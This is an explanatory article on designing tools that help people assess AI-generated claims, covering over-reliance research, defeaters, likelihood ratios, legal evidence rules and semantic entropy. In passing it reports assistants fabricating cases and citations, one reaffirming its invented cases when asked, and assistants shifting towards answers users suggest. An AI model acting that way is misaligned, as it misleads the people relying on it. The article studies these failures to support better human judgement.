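# Designing tools that help people judge AI claims without steering them

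## What these tools are for, and what steering means

An assessment tool is a program or list of questions that helps a person judge what an AI system has written. It covers how the answer was produced, what happened to it before it reached the reader, and how the reader is responding to it, but not whether the answer is true. Designers build these tools because people now use information from AI systems in medical, legal and government work, where errors can do damage, and because the text gives few outward signs of being wrong.

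In this field, a claim is a statement of fact in an AI system's output that someone may believe or act on. The judge is the person who decides whether to accept the claim. Assessment tools do not give verdicts, which are statements by a tool that a claim is true, probably true, probably false or false.

These tools are meant for situations like this invented one. An official who already favours a reading programme reads in a memo that "a 2024 trial found the reading programme raised scores by 12%". A colleague pasted the sentence from an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in ordinary language.

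### Why fluent text is hard to judge

Readers tend to believe a sentence more when it is easy to read. This habit has some basis with human writers, since a person who writes a clear and specific sentence about a trial has usually read something about it. But large language models, the programs behind AI assistants, generate text by predicting likely continuations, and can write as smoothly about a trial that never took place as about a real one. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) calls this a fluency trap. In its experiment, readers who had no other signals to go on gave fluent fabrications a mean rating of 6.28 and true text a mean of 5.78, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = .43). This one null result does not prove that readers can never tell the two apart. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators recognised errors less well as answers became more plausible and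 fluent.

Other features of the text add to the difficulty. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models state fabrications as confidently as facts, imitate experts by using citations and orderly structure, and tend to agree with the user. An error that matches what the reader already believes is therefore especially easy to miss. The sentence in the memo is short and includes a date and a number, and the official would like it to be true.

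Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output that the judge should have rejected. This excludes errors that the judge had no means of noticing. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented; the lawyers could have caught the error by looking the cases up. Researchers commonly use a wider definition that also covers handing a decision to a system that should not make it. On either definition, over-reliance is a behavior, and people can over-rely on a system they don't trust much, for instance to save time. The opposite failure, under-reliance, means rejecting correct output. A tool that made the official doubt every sentence from an AI assistant would reduce over-reliance without making the official any better at judging.

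Practice with an assistant does not reliably fix the problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with a language model before answering again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model still persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the always-right one. These were hard questions (an earlier sample got 47% of them right, about what guessing would give), and few real assistants are wrong every time. Still, most people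 who use an assistant at work don't get this feedback, so the official could read AI-written memos for a year and never learn which figures were wrong.

### Three kinds of help

A program could help the official by giving a verdict, such as "this is false". This is quick and requires no effort from the official, but it makes the official depend on the checking program. If that program is itself a language model, its mistakes may be as fluent as the original ones.

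A program could instead recommend a decision and give a reason, such as "leave the figure out, because the answer names no source for it". Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates this kind of help with an imaginary friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to decide and why, even when unsure. In several of the experiments that Miller reviews, reasons did not help people catch bad recommendations, as designers had hoped they would. In some cases explanations increased over-reliance, apparently because participants paid them little attention. Other studies found benefits. Miller attributes the failures to fixation, meaning that people who are given a recommendation look for support for it and neglect the alternatives. He prefers a second friend, Prudence, who asks what you are proposing and offers evidence for and against it without ever giving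 an answer. He calls this approach evaluative AI.

An assessment tool helps by reporting the conditions behind the claim. For the memo, the report might read: "The assistant's answer names no source for the trial. The next sentence of the answer, which the memo omits, limits the figure to pupils who attended every session." The official learns nothing directly about whether the programme works, and has more left to do than after a verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI system and how reliable it is, and a report on conditions does some of each.

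In practice, a report can amount to a verdict. A designer who lists only damaging conditions and words them all as warnings is telling the official what to think, even without using the word "false".

### Production, transmission and reception

The conditions behind a claim fall into three stages. The first is production, which is how the system generated the answer. It includes what the colleague typed, whether the assistant searched for documents or worked only from its training, and which model and settings it used. "What is the evidence on this programme?" and "Give me evidence that this programme works" are different requests, but the memo doesn't show what the colleague asked.

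Transmission is what happened to the answer on its way to the reader. The colleague copied one sentence and left out the next, which qualified it. The sentence also moved from a chat window into a departmental memo, where it looks like something a member of staff has checked.

Reception is how the reader responds to the information. The official wants the programme to succeed, and may scrutinise a welcome number less than a sceptic would. A problem at any one stage is enough to mislead the reader. Even if an assistant describes a real trial correctly, the official can still form a false belief because of something a colleague cut.

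In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, gave the Home Secretary his preliminary views on a similar case in English policing. Before a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, West Midlands Police wrote a report for the local safety advisory group, which had to consider whether away supporters should have tickets. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. One interviewee told the inspectors that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, although the Chief Constable had said that the force used no AI tools for the report. Some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the force had not properly validated all of it. The group's chair had meant to rely on the report to reconsider the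 whole question.

Cooke also found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, in the force's view of how the Maccabi fans would behave, but he did not say this was why the false match was not caught. The false match also cannot explain the group's original advice to admit no away fans, because the group gave that advice on 16 October 2025, eight days before the date of the written report. Cooke numbers eight inaccuracies in the report and connects only the false match with AI; several of the others are overstatements. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) was still investigating the conduct of the former Chief Constable, three officers and a member of staff in connection with the ban.

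Invented sources have appeared in other official documents too. George (2026) reports in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* that the South African government withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated.

### Influence and steering

A tool that never changed anyone's mind would be useless. An official who learns that the assistant named no source for the 12% figure should trust it less, and a designer who treated every change of mind as harm would have to hide the lack of a source. Designers therefore need a way to separate the effects they want from the effects they should avoid, which are called steering. Steering is a change in the judge's conclusion that the evidence the tool reports does not account for.

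In the first case, the tool helps the official by showing the sentence that the colleague left out, which limits the 12% figure to pupils who attended every session. The official had been ready to tell a minister that the programme raises scores by 12%, and now asks for the result for everyone who enrolled. The omitted sentence comes from the same unsourced answer, so it does not establish what the trial found, but anyone prepared to believe the figure has as much reason to believe the limit on it. The official has changed position against a personal preference and can point to the words that caused the change.

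Now suppose a different tool reports only that the sentence came from an AI assistant, under a red banner reading "HIGH RISK". The official concludes that the trial never took place and cuts the programme from the budget. The sentence's origin is a good reason to ask for a source, but the official went further and rejected the claim because of the banner. This would be steering even if the trial turned out to be invented, because the same banner would have appeared over a correct figure. A row of green ticks can steer an official towards accepting a claim in the same way.

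The problem can also arise with real labels that disclose the use of AI. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which such labels made people rate news headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Part of that drop may be reasonable, if readers had grounds to think that AI-written headlines are false more often. The size of the drop that the label justifies depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the label is if the headline is true than if it is false, and any drop beyond that is steering.

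The definition concerns how a judge reaches a conclusion, so counting right and wrong answers cannot show whether steering occurred. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) distinguish warranted reliance from reliance that is "behaviourally induced". One user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence and its uncertainty, while another accepts it because the interface encourages deference, and both count as successes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of over-reliance measures based only on results.

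The words "account for" are hard to apply because someone has to decide how far a piece of evidence ought to move a reasonable person. Careful people will disagree about that, especially if they began with different beliefs about reading programmes. Some cases are easier. If two groups of similar officials receive identical facts, but one group sees them under a red banner and the other in plain type, and their conclusions differ by more than chance would produce, the facts cannot explain the difference.

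### Where the idea comes from, and when a fact-check is better

The practice of looking at how a claim arose before asking whether it is true comes from science studies, the field that examines how researchers work and how their results gain acceptance. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* (1979) treated scientific facts as products of particular laboratory practices, which an observer could describe. Kelly (2025), in *The Epistemic Suite*, applied this approach to AI output. His first principle is to establish how a system produced an answer, including the prompt and training data, before evaluating the answer's claims. The Suite is a set of diagnostic questions about the conditions under which AI claims are "produced, transmitted, and received", and it gives no verdict.

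Kelly chose this order because he thinks people have begun to judge AI answers by their performance, meaning a confident tone, a tidy structure and perhaps a citation, when they should look for reasons. He warns that some remedies make this worse. Requiring every answer to carry sources or an official-looking explanation can make answers seem more formal, and so more persuasive, even when the sources are irrelevant. The warning applies equally to assessment tools, whose reports also look official. Kelly developed the Suite through conceptual design and reflection on possible uses, so his paper is an argument for asking questions in a certain order, not evidence that people who do so judge better.

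An obvious objection is that the origin of a claim does not settle its truth, since a careless process can produce a true sentence. Kelly replies in part that words such as "error" presuppose that someone outside the model can see the right answer, and that readers who get their whole picture from an AI system cannot. That is sometimes so, but a reader could have checked the match between Maccabi and West Ham against a list of fixtures in a minute, and no study of Copilot's settings could have settled the matter as well.

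When the truth is available in this way, a plain fact-check is the better tool. The experiments by Jones and colleagues lend some support to this, since participants learned to discount a bad assistant only when they saw the correct answers. However, those answers came after each decision, so the result shows the value of knowing the truth but does not test any fact-checking product. The effort required also matters. Miller recommends his own approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore, and Kelly would spend far less effort on a casual chat than on a medical recommendation.

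If the colleague can find the 2024 trial, the official should read it. An assessment of conditions becomes useful when nobody can find the trial, or when the budget closes before anyone has time to look.

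## Deciding what the tool may say about a claim

Suppose the colleague has looked for the 2024 trial and cannot find it. The official has the sentence in the memo and a report that the assistant's answer names no source. How much that report should lower the official's confidence in the 12% figure depends on how a claim's origin bears on its truth, and a designer has to settle that before deciding which sentences belong in the report.

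### Rebutting and undercutting

People usually take a statement at face value until they learn something that counts against it. Philosophers say the statement gives them a prima facie reason, which creates a presumption in favour of a conclusion. Later information may defeat that presumption. John Pollock, in *Justification and Defeat*, calls such information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* summarises his second kind, the undercutting defeater, as a reason to doubt that the usual relationship between the premises and the conclusion holds.

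Pollock's example is an object that looks red. If the owner tells a visitor that the object is white, the visitor has a rebutting defeater. If the visitor instead notices a red lamp above the object, the visitor has an undercutting defeater. Both red and white things look red under a red lamp, so the lamp removes the visitor's reason for thinking the object is red without giving any reason to think it is another colour.

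In the memo example, a complete register of education trials with no entry for this programme would rebut the claim. If the colleague had typed "Give me evidence that this programme works", that request would undercut the claim, because an assistant that tends to agree with its users might supply a favourable figure whether or not anyone had found one. An official who learns of the request has less reason to believe the figure but no new reason to think the programme fails.

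Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the colleague recovers the rest of the chat and finds a link to the published trial, the missing source no longer matters and the original reason applies again. A tool should therefore list what it examined ("the copied answer, without the rest of the chat") so readers know what could overturn its findings.

Designers of these tools can expect to be accused of the genetic fallacy, which is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. Pollock's distinction also answers this accusation. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, and the daydream is not evidence for or against it. An official who concludes that the 12% figure must be false because an AI system wrote it makes the same mistake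 as someone who rejects the ring structure because it came from a daydream.

However, withdrawing belief from a claim is not a fallacy when the claim's origin was the only reason for believing it. Kekulé's readers had experimental evidence, while the official has only the assistant's word. If the official later reads the published trial, the wording of the colleague's request no longer matters. The force of an undercutting defeater depends on what other support the person judging the claim has, and the tool usually lacks that information.

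### What an origin does to the odds

Most facts about an answer's origin only partly reduce its support. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the reduction. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

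The prior odds are the judge's odds before learning that the assistant made the claim, and the posterior odds are the judge's odds afterwards. Here the likelihood ratio is the probability that the assistant would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the same probability if it were false. The rule follows from the usual form of Bayes' theorem:

P(true | asserted) = P(true) × P(asserted | true) / P(asserted)

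The equation for "false" has the same shape. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(asserted) and leaves the odds form.

Suppose an assistant asserts claims of this kind 90% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. Its assertion then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 90/30, or 3. An official who gave the claim a 50% chance starts with odds of 1 to 1 and moves to 3 to 1, which is 75%. A sceptical official who gave it 10% starts at 1 to 9 and moves to 3 to 9, which is 25%. Counting cases gives the same 25%. If 100 of 1,000 such claims are true, the assistant asserts 90 of the true ones and 270 of the 900 false ones, so 90 of the 360 claims it asserts are true.

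If the assistant asserts such claims 90% of the time whether they are true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1. Its assertion is then no evidence either way, so an official who had moved from 50% to 75% because of it should go back to 50%. A complete undercutting defeater has this effect, which is different from showing that the claim is false. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, as a rebutting defeater does.

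| Belief before the assistant's answer | After, with a ratio of 3 | After, with a ratio of 1 | After, with a ratio of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 96% | 90% | 75% |

The officials who started at 50% and 10% still disagree after learning that the ratio is 1, because they hold different views about reading programmes, which the tool has no information about. A verdict of "probably false" would have pushed both towards the same conclusion. An official who first heard of the trial in the memo may have no earlier view to return to, and would then have to ask how often programmes of this kind raise scores by so much.

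The arithmetic also shows why designers must word findings precisely. "The assistant found no source" could mean that the assistant never searched, which undercuts the claim but gives little evidence that the trial does not exist. It could also mean that the assistant searched and found nothing, which is some evidence that the trial does not exist. Suppose a search would miss a real trial 20% of the time and would come back empty 95% of the time if there were no trial. The ratio for an empty search is then 20/95, or about 0.21, and an official who gave the trial an even chance of existing should now give it about 17%.

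Repetition can also mislead readers. Karnatak and colleagues report that one of the lawyers who filed six invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it reaffirmed them. If an assistant confirms its own inventions as readily as real cases, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that a case exists. Ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent (statisticians often add the logarithms instead, and call each one a weight of evidence). The warnings "the answer names no source" and "the answer contains no links" may be the same fact in different words, and a tool that lists them separately encourages readers to count it twice.

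### Forensic scientists report a ratio and stop

Many forensic laboratories, particularly in Europe, already divide the work this way. When a trace from a crime scene matches a suspect, the scientist reports how much more probable the findings are if the suspect left the trace than if someone else did. The scientist does not give the probability that the suspect left it, because that also depends on the prior odds, which the court assesses from the rest of the case, such as an alibi or a witness. The court also decides guilt, since a person can leave a trace at a crime scene without committing the crime.

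Lay people can misread these ratios badly. Suppose one unrelated person in a million shares the DNA profile found in a bloodstain, which gives a ratio of about a million. Suppose also that two million other people could have left the stain and that the court has no other evidence. The prior odds that the suspect left it are 1 to 2 million and the posterior odds are 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. Counting people gives the same answer, because about two of the other two million would match, which makes the suspect one of roughly three candidates. A juror might take "one in a million" to be the chance that someone else left the stain, given that the suspect matches, when it is the chance that the suspect would match if someone else had left it. Lawyers and statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

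People can misread weak evidence in a different way. A likelihood ratio of 2 slightly favours the prosecution, but a juror who expected stronger evidence may think it favours the defence. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

A tool that printed ratios would have the same problem. An official who reads that an assistant asserts such claims "30% of the time when they are false" may conclude that this claim has a 30% chance of being false. For the sceptical official in the example, the correct figure is 75%. The forensic division of labour is logically sound, but designers cannot count on readers to do the multiplication.

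AI tools also lack the kind of data used to calculate a DNA ratio. Laboratories can estimate how common a DNA profile is from samples of the population, but nobody has comparable figures for what assistants write about reading programmes. A tool can therefore usually report only facts that bear on the ratio, such as the wording of the request, and let the person judging the claim decide roughly how much they matter.

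### Trial judges screen methods

American courts similarly separate a method from its result. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects, and the Supreme Court had to decide which scientific experts a jury could hear. It told federal trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the opinion. It suggested that they ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use and how widely the field accepts it. Judges were to focus on principles and methods and leave the conclusions to the jury.

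The comparison with an assessment tool is imperfect because a trial judge who rejects a method keeps the opinion from the jury, while the official has already read the memo. A tool's report is therefore closer to cross-examination, where jurors hear an opinion and then learn what it is based on.

Four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court recognised a limit to the separation, writing that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another". An electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, industrial chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with very large doses. Animal studies can be a good method, but the trial judge excluded the testimony because these studies were too far from the case of an adult man with much smaller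 exposure. The Supreme Court held that this was within the judge's discretion.

AI answers can have the same kind of gap. Karnatak and colleagues describe an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of three commercial legal research assistants that link their answers to legal sources. The assistants gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of the queries, including answers that cited a real source for something it did not support. A tool that checked only whether the assistant had searched and whether the source existed would have missed those citation errors, because finding them required comparing the source with the sentence that cited it.

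A tool cannot avoid the content of a claim entirely, but it can limit itself to questions that can be answered without deciding whether the claim is true. If an AI answer says that a programme raised scores by 12% and cites a page as its source, the tool can report that the page does not contain that figure. The programme may still have raised scores by 12%.

### Proposed Rule 707

For the past three years, a committee of the federal judiciary has been considering whether the tests for experts should also cover AI output that no expert presents. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702, which now contains the *Daubert* tests, applies to AI when a testifying expert relies on it. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the output directly, or through a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works,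 and nobody can cross-examine the program.

The proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by requiring a party that offers such output to show that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The committee published a first draft in August 2025, received more than 70 written comments, and held two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

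Opinion on the draft was divided. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 already covered the problem, and the American Association for Justice feared that the draft would apply to evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only wealthy parties could pay for the experts. On the other side, Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that litigators warned that courts were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

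In May 2026 the committee rewrote draft Rule 707 but did not recommend adopting it. The new text covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. It requires notice to the other side and an expert's explanation of how the system produced its output reliably, though a trial judge could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee agreed that this version would need a new round of public comment if it went forward, and decided to consult technical experts first. Those experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.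 The rule is therefore a draft with no legal force and poor prospects of adoption.

The draft is still useful to designers because of the explanatory note that Furman reproduces with it. In the note, the committee expects a trial judge to consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps or deletes, whether someone could reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system. A tool could report on most of these without taking a position on the claim.

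The note also distinguishes authenticity from reliability. A certificate can establish that a particular program produced a document, but the document can still be wrong. For the memo, the statement "this is exactly what the assistant wrote" rules out a copying error but gives no evidence that the assistant is reliable.

Under a companion draft on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI, a party could not demand an inquiry into a video merely by calling it a deepfake. The committee cites *United States v. Peterson*, where the court refused to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. The warning "AI systems sometimes make things up" is similarly unconnected to any particular claim. If it appears under every AI answer, it cannot help the official tell true answers from false ones. It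 may still help a reader who believes that computers do not make mistakes, and the committee suggests a general caution of that kind for jurors. A tool could give the warning once, in its introduction, rather than attach it to individual claims.

### Where reliability figures come from

A critic could accept all of this and still object that the tool relies on other people's verdicts while claiming to leave truth to the reader. Someone had to sort claims into true and false before anyone could calculate that the assistant asserts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The evaluators of the legal assistants had to read the law and decide which answers were wrong. The draft Rule 707 depends on the same work. Where nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the committee would accept validation studies that show a low error rate, and those studies compare outputs with known answers.

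The critic is right about reliability figures. A tool that quotes an error rate takes a position on every claim in the test and relies on whoever marked the answers. Kelly, who doubts that there is a fixed ground truth to measure against, would find this hard to accept. But the tool can quote an error rate without taking a position on the 12% figure, just as a manufacturer can check a thermometer at known temperatures without diagnosing the patient a doctor later uses it on. Its designers should therefore say only that the tool takes no position on this claim, not that it avoids judgments about truth altogether.

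To estimate reliability from known cases, somebody has to decide which ones resemble the case at hand. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise its limits in a specific case. An assistant might do well on famous medical trials and badly on local reading programmes, so the designer's choice of comparison cases determines the estimate.

An accuracy figure is also easy to mistake for a likelihood ratio. The assistant in the worked example had a ratio of 3, so 75% of its assertions would be correct in a test where half the claims were true, but only 25% in a test where a tenth were true. If a tool reports that "this assistant is right 75% of the time", it brings the test's mix of claims into the official's decision. The official will probably conclude that the 12% figure has a 75% chance of being right, which amounts to a verdict from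 the tool.

Some undercutting defeaters can be found without any answers marked true or false. The colleague could ask the same assistant for evidence that the programme does not work. If it just as confidently described a trial in which scores fell by 12%, the official could suspect that its answers depended on what it was asked to find, even without knowing which trial was real, if either was. One pair of answers is a small sample, and the assistant might have found two real trials with opposite results, so the official should look at the sources before concluding much. Still, the comparison is evidence about how the figure arose.

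A neutral request and a tidy chat log do not show that an assistant is usually right. Showing that requires cases where the correct answer is known. A tool without such cases can more easily weaken a claim's support than strengthen it, so its readers may come to believe all claims less, including true ones.

### A rule for designers

A tool may state any fact about a claim's history that a person could check without first finding out whether the claim is true, as long as the tool also states which questions the fact doesn't answer. The rule gives these results for the memo.

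| Statement | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant's answer names no source for the trial. The trial may still exist." | Yes | Anyone can check it by reading the answer. |
| "The assistant searched the web and found no such trial. Unpublished trials would not appear." | Yes | The search record settles it. It counts against the claim, but the official decides how much. |
| "The page cited does not contain the figure 12%. Another source may." | Yes | Anyone can check it by reading the page. |
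| "This assistant is right 75% of the time." | Only with details of the test | The reader needs to know what the questions were, who marked them and how many of the tested claims were true. |
| "HIGH RISK" | No | It states no fact that anyone could check. |
| "This figure is probably invented." | No | It is a verdict. |

The rule excludes direct evidence about the world, such as the fixture list in the Maccabi case, which belongs in a fact-check. A tool that finds such a list should still link to it, since hiding it to stay neutral would be perverse.

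A tool could follow the rule in every sentence and still report only damaging facts. Designers should therefore fix the list of checks before seeing the claim, run all of them each time, and report favourable results as plainly as unfavourable ones. For example, if the answer links to a page that contains the figure, the tool should report that to the official. Such a report is meant to be a boost, which strengthens people's own ability to decide, rather than a nudge, which influences their choices through how information is presented.

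Some checks will fail because the record is missing. "The chat log was not available" and "the chat log shows no search" are different findings, and if the tool left out either one, the reader could assume that all was well. But reporting too many gaps can make a tool look weak. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, an assistant that answers from a collection of World Bank reports and declines when the reports do not support an answer. When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA-AI declined 40–70% of the time, and users concluded that the system was weak. Once the collection had more than 4,000, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could read a refusal as information about the evidence. This was observed in a deployment, not an experiment, but it suggests that a tool that returns "unknown" for most of its checks is not ready for the official to use.

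## Examining how an answer was produced

The colleague has found the original chat in the assistant's history. The request was "Find evidence that the programme works", and the answer contains the sentence that went into the memo. A tool can read the chat log, repeat the request, look at what the assistant wrote about its confidence and reasoning, and search the assistant's training data for matching text.

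The log is the most dependable of these because software wrote it while the assistant was answering, whereas an assistant's description of its own workings is just more generated text. Kelly holds that a model's claim to have run a diagnostic procedure is itself something to diagnose, not evidence that the procedure took place. A tool should be as cautious about an assistant's other accounts of what it did, and should never use them to fill a gap in the log.

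### What the log contains

The log or the provider's interface usually shows the model's name, its version and the date. These details let someone else repeat the request. They also help indicate what the model could have read, because its training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Unless the assistant searches, it cannot draw on a trial published after the cutoff.

Providers publish their models' knowledge cutoffs, and outsiders can estimate them. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a post on a personal blog, describes a multiple-choice quiz about the events of particular days, which shows roughly when a model's answers stop being better than guesses. The post speculates that all of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards come from one training run ending around late December 2025. If so, getting the same figure from two of those versions is only weak confirmation,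 since both learned from much the same text. For the memo, a cutoff in late 2025 means that the model could have read about a 2024 trial, but it doesn't show that any report of the trial was in the training text.

Besides the last line the colleague typed, the full prompt includes earlier messages, attached files, any notes the assistant keeps about the user, and instructions from the provider that users normally cannot see. If the colleague had pasted in a publisher's press release an hour earlier, the 12% might have come directly from it. A tool should copy everything it can access and state that the provider's instructions were not visible.

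The wording of a request also affects the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers the user had suggested. A tool can quote the colleague's request in full, so the official will see which answer it suggests.

A good log records each search's query and time, the pages it returned and the pages the assistant opened. If the log has no such entries, the tool can report "the log records no search". When there was a search, the list of pages depends on which sources the assistant tends to use as well as on what evidence exists. Boston 25 News' *AI gives millions of answers every day. Here's where they come from* describes an analysis of more than 25 million citations by Muck Rack, a company that sells public relations software. ChatGPT cited sources in nearly every response and often used Wikipedia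 and news outlets, Claude cited less often and relied heavily on scientific literature, and Gemini cited Reddit far more than the others did. The analysis counted citations and did not test whether the answers were right, but an official who sees three supportive pages should know that another assistant might have fetched three different ones.

Karnatak and colleagues list "inspectable retrieval" among their conditions for warranted reliance. They think citations alone are not enough, and that users also need to understand why the system selected a source. A tool can help by listing the pages that the search returned but the answer left out, though this does not show that the assistant weighed the pages well. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that four models responded to language that sounded methodological, but gave a source with impossible statistics almost the same weight as one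 with valid statistics. Switching on step-by-step reasoning did not fix this. If a page appears in the log, the assistant had access to it, but someone still has to compare the page with the claim.

### Asking the same question again

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A tool can repeat a request to see how consistently the model gives the same figure. The usual measure is semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a range of models.

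1. Put the same request to the same model several times, each time in a new chat so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, so "scores rose by 12%" joins "a 12% gain in scores" but not "scores rose by 5%".
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by the total, which gives a proportion p for each group.
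4. Compute the entropy, where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the tool sends the colleague's request ten times. Four answers give 12%, three give 5% and three say that the trial found no effect. The proportions are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 ≈ 1.09

If nine answers had given 12% and one had given 5%, H would be about 0.33. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally common answers that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to interpret than H.

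| How ten answers divide | H | Equivalent number of equally common answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 | 1 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Four, three and three | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| All ten different | 2.30 | 10 |

This version uses counts. A fuller version weights the answers by the probabilities the model assigned to their words, but some providers don't reveal those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

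The tool may report, "Asked the same thing ten times, the assistant gave 12% four times, 5% three times and no effect three times." If all ten answers describe the same trial, at least six must be wrong, and the official can work that out without knowing the true result. The proportions measure what the model tends to write, so four answers out of ten do not mean that the 12% figure has a 40% chance of being true. How much they should change the official's view depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the assistant's answers vary like this when a figure is true with how often they do when it is false.

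The counts are also more useful to the official than the entropy, because the entropy depends on how the tool groups the answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to a single claim by sorting each new answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Under that rule, the answers giving 5% and those giving no effect fall into one group, because both contradict the 12% figure. The split becomes four to six and H falls to about 0.67, although the ten answers have not changed. Grouping too finely can instead make the entropy too high. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of a television service, where their method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

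Ten answers are also a small sample. If a model gives some other figure 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of the ten answers will include it. Agreement also depends on temperature, a setting developers can use to control how much answers vary. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so agreement means very little.

### The 2024 results

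Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for one kind of error, confabulation, which they define as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right protein variant as the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, and sometimes named a neighbouring one.

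"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" compares uncertainty measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy with ten answers per question averaged 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, averaged 0.691.

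Longer texts needed more preparation, because a second biography of the same person may cover different facts. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question. This method also outperformed simpler checks on 150 claims about 21 people. A tool for the memo would need the same preparation, since the official cares about one sentence in a longer answer.

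The 30 combinations used models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now several generations old. The figures show that the idea worked on those models, but 0.790 can't be taken as the accuracy of a check on a current assistant.

### When every answer agrees

A model can be consistently wrong. Suppose the programme's publisher issued a press release with a false figure of 12%, hundreds of websites copied it, and the model was later trained on their text. All ten answers might then give 12%, and H would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such cases from the start, writing that their method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

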